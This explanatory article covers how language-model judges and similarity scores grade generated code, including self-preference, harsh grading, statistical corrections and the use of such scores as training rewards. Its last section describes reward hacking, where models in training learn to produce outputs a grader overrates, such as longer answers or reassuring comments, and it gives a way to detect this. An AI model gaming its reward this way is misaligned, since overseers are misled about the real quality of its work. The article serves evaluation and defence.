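Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour programs written by itself or by models in its family. It is hard to measure because a strong model's programs may really be better than the alternatives.

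One proposed cause is familiarity. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if every token has a probability of 0.9. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model. Compared with human evaluators, the judges gave higher ratings to low-perplexity text, whether or not they had written it. If that explains self-preference, judges should also favor output from related models with similar training data.

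*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that self-preference also seems to depend partly on the style of the responses and on the data used in the judge's post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

With code, a shared misunderstanding could have the same effect. A model that mistakes `if v` for a check for `None` may write candidate A and later approve it as a judge. Telling a judge that a program came from its own model family seems to matter less. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, doing so shifted the two Qwen models' choices in code generation by about one percentage point.

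To separate bias from quality, researchers need an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* uses the verdicts of other language models, which may also be biased. For code, researchers can use test results instead. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, compared the number of programs a judge accepts with the number that pass their tests, separately for each code author, human or model. If 50 of a model's 100 programs pass and the judge accepts 60, the judge overrates that model. If it accepts 50, those may not be the 50 that passed. According to Farrag, these judges underrated human-written code in both Java and Python.

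The most detailed results for code come from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own solutions to tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, against solutions by seven other models. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders and could declare a tie.

Much of the self-preference was justified. Models that wrote better code were also better judges (correlation 0.90) and chose their own programs more often. But when the judge's program was wrong and the other was right, large models still preferred their own roughly 50% to 75% of the time, although they chose their own in less than 40% of all comparisons.

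This is a serious failure, but it doesn't prove that authorship caused it. A model is most likely to write a wrong program for a task it finds difficult, and it might accept another model's wrong program for the same task just as easily. A fair test needs to compare the two cases. It can use the same table as the one above for references, with judges X and Y in the rows and the share of each model's failing programs that each judge accepts in the cells. If X accepts a larger share of its own failing programs than Y does, but a smaller share of Y's, neither X's general leniency nor the difficulty of either set of programs can explain the whole pattern.

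Having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful kind of self-preference, and models trained to reason at length did best. Those models also had extra training, so the longer reasoning may not fully explain their results.

A judge may also favour output from other models in its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has judges grade other models' output but never their own. It measures how much of any family preference remains after accounting for the probability the judge assigns to each text, which directly tests the familiarity explanation. No well-established figure exists yet for how much current models overrate their own code, so a team that uses the same model to write and grade code should measure it.

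### Grades that are too low

A judge can put programs in a sensible order and still grade nearly all of them too harshly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, built a set of programs with known faults to measure this. Their scale describes the work left:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ready to use |
| 4 | Works, but needs minor tidying |
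| 3 | Works, but needs major restructuring |
| 2 | Needs a small fix to work |
| 1 | Needs a large fix to work |
| 0 | Easier to rewrite |

D would probably get 5 on this scale, while A and C would get 2. A and C would each get 3 out of 4 on the CoNaLa scale, so comparing the two scales as percentages would be misleading.

Wang and colleagues started with correct programs and had language models damage them according to 45 rules, such as changing an operator to create a small bug or removing the condition that stops a recursive function. They used tests to check whether each resulting program still worked. A programmer then checked every intended grade and kept 73% of them. The final set has 1,962 programs. When other experts graded a sample of 196, they agreed almost perfectly, probably because the scale is concrete and they could see exactly what had changed.

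The researchers tested ICE-Score, CodeJudge and CodeVisionary, each with DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In CodeVisionary, judges use tools and discuss the program. Excluding programs with a grade of 0, the Spearman correlation between these methods' grades and the true grades was 0.33 to 0.49. That is only moderate, but much higher than the 0.11 to 0.15 for CodeBLEU, edit similarity and a version of chrF.

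The true grades averaged 2.94, while the judges' averages ranged from 1.39 to 2.36, which is 20% to 53% too low. CodeVisionary's tools and discussion improved DeepSeek's ranking from 0.40 to 0.49 but lowered its average grade from 2.36 to 1.58. DeepSeek may have found more to criticise because it did more analysis. Wang and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful encourages them to report faults, but their experiments don't test that explanation.

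No method could reliably tell small repairs from large ones. This is the most worrying result for partial credit, because a grade for near-correct code depends on that distinction. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, no method scored above 0.10, although the test was harder because it included style problems as well as bugs.

Harsh grading doesn't necessarily change which model wins if the same judge grades them all, but it matters when a team uses a fixed pass mark or compares averages from different judges. It can also hide differences between programs by giving many of them the lowest grades.

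*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* shows how a harsh judge can justify a bad verdict. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct:

| Main reason given | Share |
|---|---|
| A supposed error in the logic | 48.2% |
| A requirement that the task didn't contain | 14.1% |
| A supposed error at a boundary, such as `<` for `<=` | 13.2% |
| A misreading of the task | 11.7% |

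The judges' explanations usually stated that the program didn't work. They rarely cited style or speed, or mentioned that the judge was applying a stricter standard. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, explanations also sometimes contradicted the verdict. Nearly all of GPT-4o's contradictions were rejections of programs it described as correct, while most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were acceptances of programs it described as incorrect.

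Farrag's replication showed that some of these rejections were right. When the prompt asked only for a verdict, the newer models in that study still rejected between 1.9% (GLM 5.3 Flash) and 24.8% (GPT-6 Luna) of the programs labelled correct. A high rate could partly mean that a judge is good at finding real defects, so a team that measures strictness should read a sample of the rejections before concluding that the judge is too strict.

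To test the grading scale, a team can take a few dozen correct programs and make versions that need a small fix, a large fix or a complete rewrite. If the judge's average grade is too low at every level, the judge is harsh. If two levels get the same average, the judge's grades don't distinguish them, which is harder to correct than harshness.

### Different priorities from developers

A judge may assess correctness accurately and still weigh other qualities of code differently than developers do. In their comparison of 13 judges with developers' choices, Mittal and colleagues also tried to explain the disagreements. A language model and human annotators listed how pairs of answers differed, such as in clarity or error handling. A language model then marked which answer did better on each quality. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each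 judge's, and compared how much each quality counted.

The judges' preferences differed significantly from developers' in eight ways across the three settings. For code completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code was functional and logical, and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem.

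In one example, two completions started a calculation on daily share prices. One wrote out the result for the first day separately, and the other handled every day in a single loop. The developer chose the one with the separate first day, but five of the eight judges counted chose the more compact loop.

A judge should give more weight to function than to clarity if the grade is meant to find correct programs, but that priority is a bias if the grade is meant to predict which suggestion a developer will accept. The analysis uses a language model to mark the differences, so the individual weights are less certain than the overall disagreement.

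Judges trained specifically for evaluation did no better overall than general models. Mittal and colleagues suggest adding the missing criteria to the prompt, but leave that for future work. A team could test this by using half of its own human choices to select the criteria, then measuring the judge's agreement with the other half.

### Which remedies work

**Stripping comments** removes four of the six effects that Moon and colleagues measured. Their original programs had no comments, so deleting the added ones gives the judge the original text. In Python, parsing a program and printing it again with the standard `ast` module drops comments and evens out the layout, but keeps docstrings, the descriptions inside functions. However, comments can help a person who has to finish the code. If the grade is meant to cover readability, a separate prompt should grade the readability of the original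 version.

**Normalising names** has much weaker support. It can stop a similarity score from rewarding shared naming habits, but the new names also affect judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash became slightly stricter when Moon and colleagues used random one-letter names, and more lenient when names had two or more letters. The leniency grew as the names got longer. Renaming all candidates in the same way at least treats them equally, but meaningful names may help a judge understand the code. A team should compare accuracy with and without renaming before adopting it.

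**Swapping the order** of the two programs and judging them again controls for position bias. If the judge chooses the same program both times, that choice counts, and otherwise the pair is a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and may leave many ties, but a tie is less misleading than a choice that depends on position. Swapping doesn't help with a misleading comment, because the comment moves with the program.

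**Using judges from several families** should dilute self-preference. If one of four judges gives its own family an extra 0.4 points and the others are neutral, the average contains only 0.1 points of bias. But averaging can't cancel an error that all the judges share, and the "correct code" comment made every judge in Moon's main results more lenient. The combined judges that Amin and colleagues tried were no more accurate than the best single one, though this result concerns accuracy rather than bias. Dropping a judge only when it would grade its own family means that different candidates are graded by judges of different strictness. It is better to use judges unrelated to any model in the comparison, if enough good ones are available.

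**Running the judge's proposed fix** can overturn some unfair rejections. Jin and Chen's method asks the judge to repair any program it rejects, then runs both versions on tests and extra generated inputs. If the judge rejects D and rewrites it as the reference solution, the two versions behave identically, so the method overturns the rejection. If the judge rejects A and adds `is not None`, the outputs differ when a value is zero, so the rejection stands.

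In the original experiment, this cut the average rate of false rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. However, the method used the benchmark's own tests, and a team that has those has little need for a judge. Farrag found a smaller drop with newer models, from 12.5% to 8.6% on Python programs, partly because there were fewer false rejections to begin with. The results were almost the same when the method used only the examples in the task description, so it can help a team that can run code but has no full test suite. The version with the full tests also led the judge to accept 11 buggy programs that it had correctly rejected before.

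**Calibrating on human grades** can correct a judge that is consistently too harsh. The simplest way is to have people grade a sample of the same programs, then replace each of the judge's grades with the average human grade for the programs that received it. If people give an average of 2.8 to the programs the judge gave a 2, every 2 becomes 2.8. Wang and colleagues recommend calibration, but their experiments measure the harshness, not how well a correction works. The team should check the correction on human-graded programs left out of the calculation.

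This kind of calibration can't separate two programs that the judge graded the same. It can also leave self-preference in place, because the same correction applies to every model's programs. After calibrating, the team should compare the remaining errors for each model. If individual errors have a standard deviation of one grade and there are 50 human-graded programs per model, the difference between two models' average errors has a standard error of 0.2 grades. Fifty programs per model are enough to reveal a bias of half a grade, but reliably detecting a bias of a tenth of a grade would take well over a thousand.

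## Combining similarity with tests and reporting the result

How to grade a program depends on what you can check it against. A team may have good tests, tests that miss many bugs, a reference solution without tests, or only the task description.

| What the team has | Score to use | What the score can show | What a person should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests | The test result, with similarity ranking only the failures | How many programs work, and roughly which failures are closest to working | Failures that look like the reference |
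| Weak tests | The test result, plus a search for inputs where candidate and reference behave differently | That nobody has found a fault yet | Each difference in behaviour, and cases where the tests and a judge disagree |
| Only a reference solution | A judge that compares the two programs, or chrF or an embedding score if a judge costs too much | Probable correctness from a judge, or resemblance to one solution from the cheaper scores | A random sample, by running the programs if possible |
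| Only a task description | A judge's verdict | The judge's opinion, until a sample confirms it | A larger random sample, with tests written for it |

### Good tests

When the tests are good, every passing program should get full marks. Ranking passing programs by similarity can only add mistakes, such as placing D below a copy of the reference. A grader can rank failing programs by pass ratio and use similarity to break ties.

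Dibia and colleagues suggest using a combined score to choose which model to give programmers, but looking at the two measures separately to find out what is wrong with a model, because poor results on each have different remedies. If a model keeps failing tests on recursive problems, it may need more training data of that kind. If its programs need a lot of editing, a better interface could show programmers which lines are most likely to need changes.

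The same study suggests using limited human grading on programs that fail the tests but look like the reference. The value of these programs was hardest to predict, so a human grade adds the most information there. They may also need more than one grader. When two programmers in the study rated the same program, they gave the same score half the time and differed by more than one point out of five in a quarter of cases.

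Grading one group more heavily distorts a simple average, so the team has to weight each group by its real size. In this invented example, people grade 100 of 1,000 programs from 0 to 4:

| Group | Programs | Graded | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 600 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Fails, looks similar | 150 | 60 | 2.2 |
| Fails, looks different | 250 | 20 | 0.6 |

The plain average of the 100 grades is 2.20. The weighted average is 0.60 × 3.8 + 0.15 × 2.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 2.76, which is the better estimate for all 1,000 programs.

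Sampling may be unnecessary when a current model is tested on simple tasks. A model that solves 95% of the HumanEval+ tasks fails about eight, and a programmer can read all of those failures.

### Weak tests

If the tests are weak but a reference solution exists, the team can run the candidate and the reference on many new inputs and look for differences. For the dictionary task, one input containing a zero would show that A is wrong, even if the original tests had missed the error.

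*SWE-Proof* (2026) applies this idea to real software issues. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches (sets of code changes) for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and an adversarial audit then looked for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the real fix. A patch passed only if the audit found no such inputs.

Two programs can behave differently without either being wrong. For example, if the task doesn't specify how to handle invalid input, both behaviours are acceptable. A person therefore has to look at the input and decide whether the task specifies what should happen. Weak tests can also reject correct code, so it is worth reading some solutions that failed the tests but were rated correct by a judge, as well as some that passed but were rated wrong.

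Low similarity should not overturn a pass here either, because it is weak evidence of a fault. A rule that failed code for being unlike the reference would reject D.

### A reference solution but no usable tests

When nobody can run the code, the best option is usually a judge that compares the candidate with the reference. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested how well such comparisons predict test results. They compared each of 200 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified with the real fix. Half the patches were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

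| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the problem and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent that can explore the project | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| The same agent, with a structured template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Text similarity, calculated with Python's `difflib` library, was right 73% of the time. Even that figure is inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same patches.

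The template made a bigger difference than access to the project. It requires the agent to state what each patch changes and trace what happens in every test before drawing a conclusion. In one example, two patches format a year as two digits, and both look right. An agent without the template assumed that `format()` was Python's built-in function. The agent with the template searched the project and found another function of the same name, which makes one of the patches crash.

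The agents in this study could read the tests but not run them. A team with no tests should expect lower accuracy. The best method also took about 40 steps per patch, which may be too many for grading thousands of programs.

A team that can only compute chrF or an embedding score can use that score to roughly rank several candidates for one task. It should not use the score to claim how many programs work without also running a sample of them.

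Even an accurate judge can give a misleading pass rate. On a harder set of 170 pairs of patches, the template version with Opus 4.5 correctly classified 93% of the equivalent pairs and 83% of the others. If a judge with those error rates graded a model that solves 20% of its tasks, the judge would pass 0.20 × 93% + 0.80 × 17%, or about 32%, of the model's solutions.

### Only a task description

Without a reference, the judge has to work out the correct behaviour. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, but it still often misjudged whether code was correct. Newer judges do much better on short programs, as Farrag found, but larger tasks are still difficult.

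Judges without a reference can be useful for choosing among several attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one of three patches, each by a different model, for every SWE-bench Verified task. The three models solved 76.1% of the tasks on average, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. The chosen patches solved 78.2%, which is about a quarter of the possible gain over the average. They solved seven more tasks than the best of the three models, a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

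A scorer trained for this job did better, though with more attempts to choose from. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to read everything an agent did on a task and estimate the chance that it had succeeded. Using it to choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash raised the share of tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0%. But versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse as the number of attempts grew, because a wrong attempt was then more likely to get a mistakenly high score and be chosen.

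For an average over many programs, the most useful check is to write tests for a random sample of the tasks. A judge can draft the tests, but a person should read them, because the same misreading of the task may affect both the judge's tests and its grades.

### Correcting a biased average with a small sample

Running tests gives better grades than a judge, which may be biased, but a judge can grade more programs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine the two kinds of grade. The method measures the judge's bias on the programs that have both, then subtracts it from the judge's average on the rest.

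Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 programs that nobody has run. The team then takes another 100 programs of the same kind, grades them with the judge and runs their tests. The judge passes 72% of these, but only 60% pass the tests.

judge's bias = 72% − 60% = 12 percentage points

corrected pass rate = 70% − 12% = 58%

The 95% confidence interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_j²/N)

where n is the number of checked programs (100) and N is the number graded only by the judge (1,000). The first variance, s_d², is for the judge's grade minus the test result, and s_j² is for the judge's grades alone.

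The first variance depends on how often the judge and the tests disagree. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 16 of the 100 checked programs and wrongly fails 4. Then s_d² is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186, and s_j² is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The margin is 8.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 49% to 67%.

The uncorrected 70% would have had a margin of only 2.8 points. It looks much more precise, but its interval doesn't come near 58%.

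The correction is easy to calculate:

```python
from math import sqrt
from statistics import mean, variance

def corrected_average(judge_unchecked, judge_checked, truth):
    gaps = [j - t for j, t in zip(judge_checked, truth)]
    estimate = mean(judge_unchecked) - mean(gaps)
    margin = 1.96 * sqrt(
        variance(gaps) / len(gaps)
        + variance(judge_unchecked) / len(judge_unchecked))
    return estimate, margin
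```

It also works with human grades from 0 to 4, provided the judge uses the same scale.

Adding a judge may improve the estimate only slightly. Running the tests alone on the 100 programs would give an estimate of 60%, with a margin of 9.6 points. Adding 1,000 judge grades reduces the margin to 8.9 points, about the same as running tests on 16 more programs. A less accurate judge can make the estimate worse. All three judges in the next table pass 72 of the 100 checked programs, but they make different numbers of mistakes.

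| Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Squared correlation with the tests | Margin | Margin with adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.58 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.34 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.16 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

The last column uses PPI++, a later version of the method. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, PPI++ adjusts how much the judge's grades contribute. A poor judge therefore gets little weight. In the middle row, the weight is about 0.58 and the corrected rate becomes 59%.

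Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations to find out when a judge is good enough to help. The resulting rule of thumb is that the squared correlation should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. Only the first judge in the table reaches 0.4, although the second agrees with the tests on 80% of the programs. Arawjo's free Python package, `evalstats`, makes these corrections automatically and gives no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

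The method has two conditions that are easy to break. The checked programs must be a random sample from the same population as the rest, so a sample weighted towards similar-looking failures needs its own adjustment. The judge must also be independent of the checked sample. If the team tunes the judge's prompt on those 100 programs, the measured bias will probably be too small.

Published uses of the method for AI evaluation mostly pair judges with human feedback, and examples for generated code seem to be rare. But the formula does not depend on the kind of output, and code is convenient because test results can often replace human labels.

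### Comparing two models

The correction matters most when a judge is used to compare two models, since its bias may differ between them. Suppose models X and Y each write 1,000 programs, and the judge passes 70% of X's and 65% of Y's. That difference is statistically significant, but if the judge overstates X's pass rate by 12 points and Y's by 4, the true rates are 58% and 61%, and Y is ahead.

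Each model therefore needs its own checked sample. If each model has 100 checked programs and a margin of about 9 points, and the samples are independent, the margin for the difference between the two models is about 13 points, which is too wide to tell which model is better here. Checking both models on the same tasks usually narrows this margin, because a hard task lowers both results.

The correction is still needed when agreement is high. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement between judges and people on numerical grades, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that such grades contain little random noise, so even a small bias towards one model becomes statistically significant. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real judge had "substantial agreement" with human raters but would still have produced a convincing and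 entirely false result. The demonstration's imagined researchers had combined several judges and checked them on separate data, but this didn't prevent the false result.

The paired bootstrap is a reasonable way to get an interval for comparisons on several hundred tasks. Arawjo's simulations suggest avoiding bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because they are often inaccurate at that size.

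### What to report

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. A similarity score needs more explanation than a pass rate because small changes in the set-up can change it. The examples in this table are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Grading model and version | CodeBERTScore's Python encoder, downloaded 3 March |
| Encoder layer, or full prompt and settings | Layer 9, F1, task description included |
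| Source of the references | One per task, written by our engineers |
| Score of unrelated code | 0.74 on average, and below 0.80 for 95% of pairs |
| Agreement with human grades | Kendall's tau of 0.45 within tasks, 200 programs, three graders each |
| Confidence interval of any difference | X leads by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05 |

The fifth row should describe the team's own programs, not a published dataset.

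Wang and colleagues' method for unrelated code also works with judges. They paired each task description with programs written for other tasks, using embeddings to favour tasks with very different meanings. Those programs should get a 0, so nobody has to check them. If a judge gives them a 1 or a 2, its other grades need the same caution as a raw embedding score.

Wang and colleagues also found that judges built from several planning and tool-use steps gave less stable grades to individual programs than simpler judges did, though their average grades over the whole benchmark hardly changed. Anyone who uses such a judge to grade single programs should therefore report how many times it graded each one and how much the grades varied.

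### Similarity as a training reward

Besides grading existing programs, a similarity score can be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is a similarity score, the model learns to raise that score, whether or not its programs get better.

A common method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others for the same task:

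advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model's four attempts at the dictionary task are A, B, C and D. These are their advantages under three rewards:

| Attempt | Edit similarity | Test result | Test result plus edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
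| A | +0.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| B | −1.1 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| C | +1.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| D | −0.8 | +1.7 | +1.1 |

Edit similarity pushes the model towards C, which does the opposite of the task, and away from D, the only correct program. The test result favours D but gives the three failing programs the same reward. Adding the two rewards favours D and penalises B, but still pushes the model somewhat towards C.

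Exact match would give all four attempts a reward of 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. This is the main argument for a similarity reward when there are no tests. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards. It used real bug fixes from GitHub to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write patches similar to the ones developers had accepted. A badly formatted answer got a reward of −1, and any other answer got the `difflib` similarity between its patch and the accepted one, from 0 to 1. A second model, trained with the exact-match reward, still had an average reward of about zero at the end of training and repaired fewer bugs.

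The similarity-trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified with the help of tests, the best result for a model of its size at the time. The system generated 500 patches per issue and chose one by running tests, some of which it had written itself. With a single attempt and the right files supplied, the model solved 34.8%, compared with 29.6% for a version trained on worked examples and 5.4% for the original Llama. Formatting probably explains most of the gap to the original Llama, because only 12% of Llama's answers were in the required format.

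The model's score also rose from 76.2% to 79.9% on HumanEval+, which doesn't measure resemblance to a patch, so it had learned more than how to imitate developers' fixes. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well, which is the problem with D.

### Similarity rewards compared with test rewards

It can make sense to avoid tests in training even when they exist. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that running each patch in its own container had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 training tasks. Its training method instead asks an LLM whether the generated patch and the real one are similar, and uses the probability of "yes" as the reward. A patch that changes nothing gets 0, so the model can't earn a reward for similarity by leaving the original code as it was.

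The resulting 14-billion-parameter model solved 43.1% of SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter model, solved 42.2%. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DeepSWE's only reward as verified task completion. The two projects used different starting models, data and tools, so this comparison doesn't show which reward is better.

*Nemotron-Cascade* also compares text similarity with judged similarity under the same conditions. The table shows the share of tasks the model solved when it had to work from files found by a search.

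| Reward | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, counting anything below 0.5 as 0 | 41.6% |
| Judged similarity | 42.3% |
| Judged similarity, counting anything below 0.5 as 0 | 42.1% |

Judged similarity did better by about one point, and by only a few tenths of a point when the model was given the right files. *Satori-SWE* (2025) also found that a trained reward model worked better than matching text.

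Shum and colleagues made the most direct comparison with tests by training the same starting model with rewards from tests, from their SWE-RM scorer, or from both added together.

| Reward | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM only | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Both | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| A poorly calibrated scorer | 21.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, training with a reward that combined SWE-RM and tests reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with SWE-RM alone progressed faster at first, then fell behind. The combined result supports using a graded score alongside tests. It doesn't show that text similarity would do as well, because SWE-RM doesn't measure similarity to a reference and its training labels came from running tests.

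The last row shows why it can be a mistake to choose a scorer by how well it picks the best attempt. Shum and colleagues compared two scorers that improved selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. The scorer that made training collapse was worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones across the whole range, and its scores were poorly *calibrated*, meaning that they didn't match the real chance of success. If attempts scoring 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, training rewards many failures almost as strongly as successes.

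### How models exploit a reward

A model in training can learn to produce outputs that a grading model overrates. The clearest example in *Nemotron-Cascade* comes from an earlier stage of training, on general chat, where the model raised its reward from a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The paper doesn't report the same behaviour with its patch-similarity reward, but models that judge code also have biases that could be exploited, such as overrating programs with reassuring comments.

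A team can set aside a few hundred tasks with good tests, keep them out of the reward, and regularly measure the model's pass rate on them during training. If the similarity reward keeps rising while the pass rate stays flat or falls, the model is probably learning to exploit the scorer. The team should also read some of the highest-scoring failures, because they may show how.

A correction for the judge's bias needs the same regular checks. The 12-point bias in the earlier example was measured on programs from one version of a model, and training changes the programs. If the judge's grades are the reward, training favours programs that the judge overrates, so the bias is likely to grow. The team therefore needs a new checked sample for each version it reports on.
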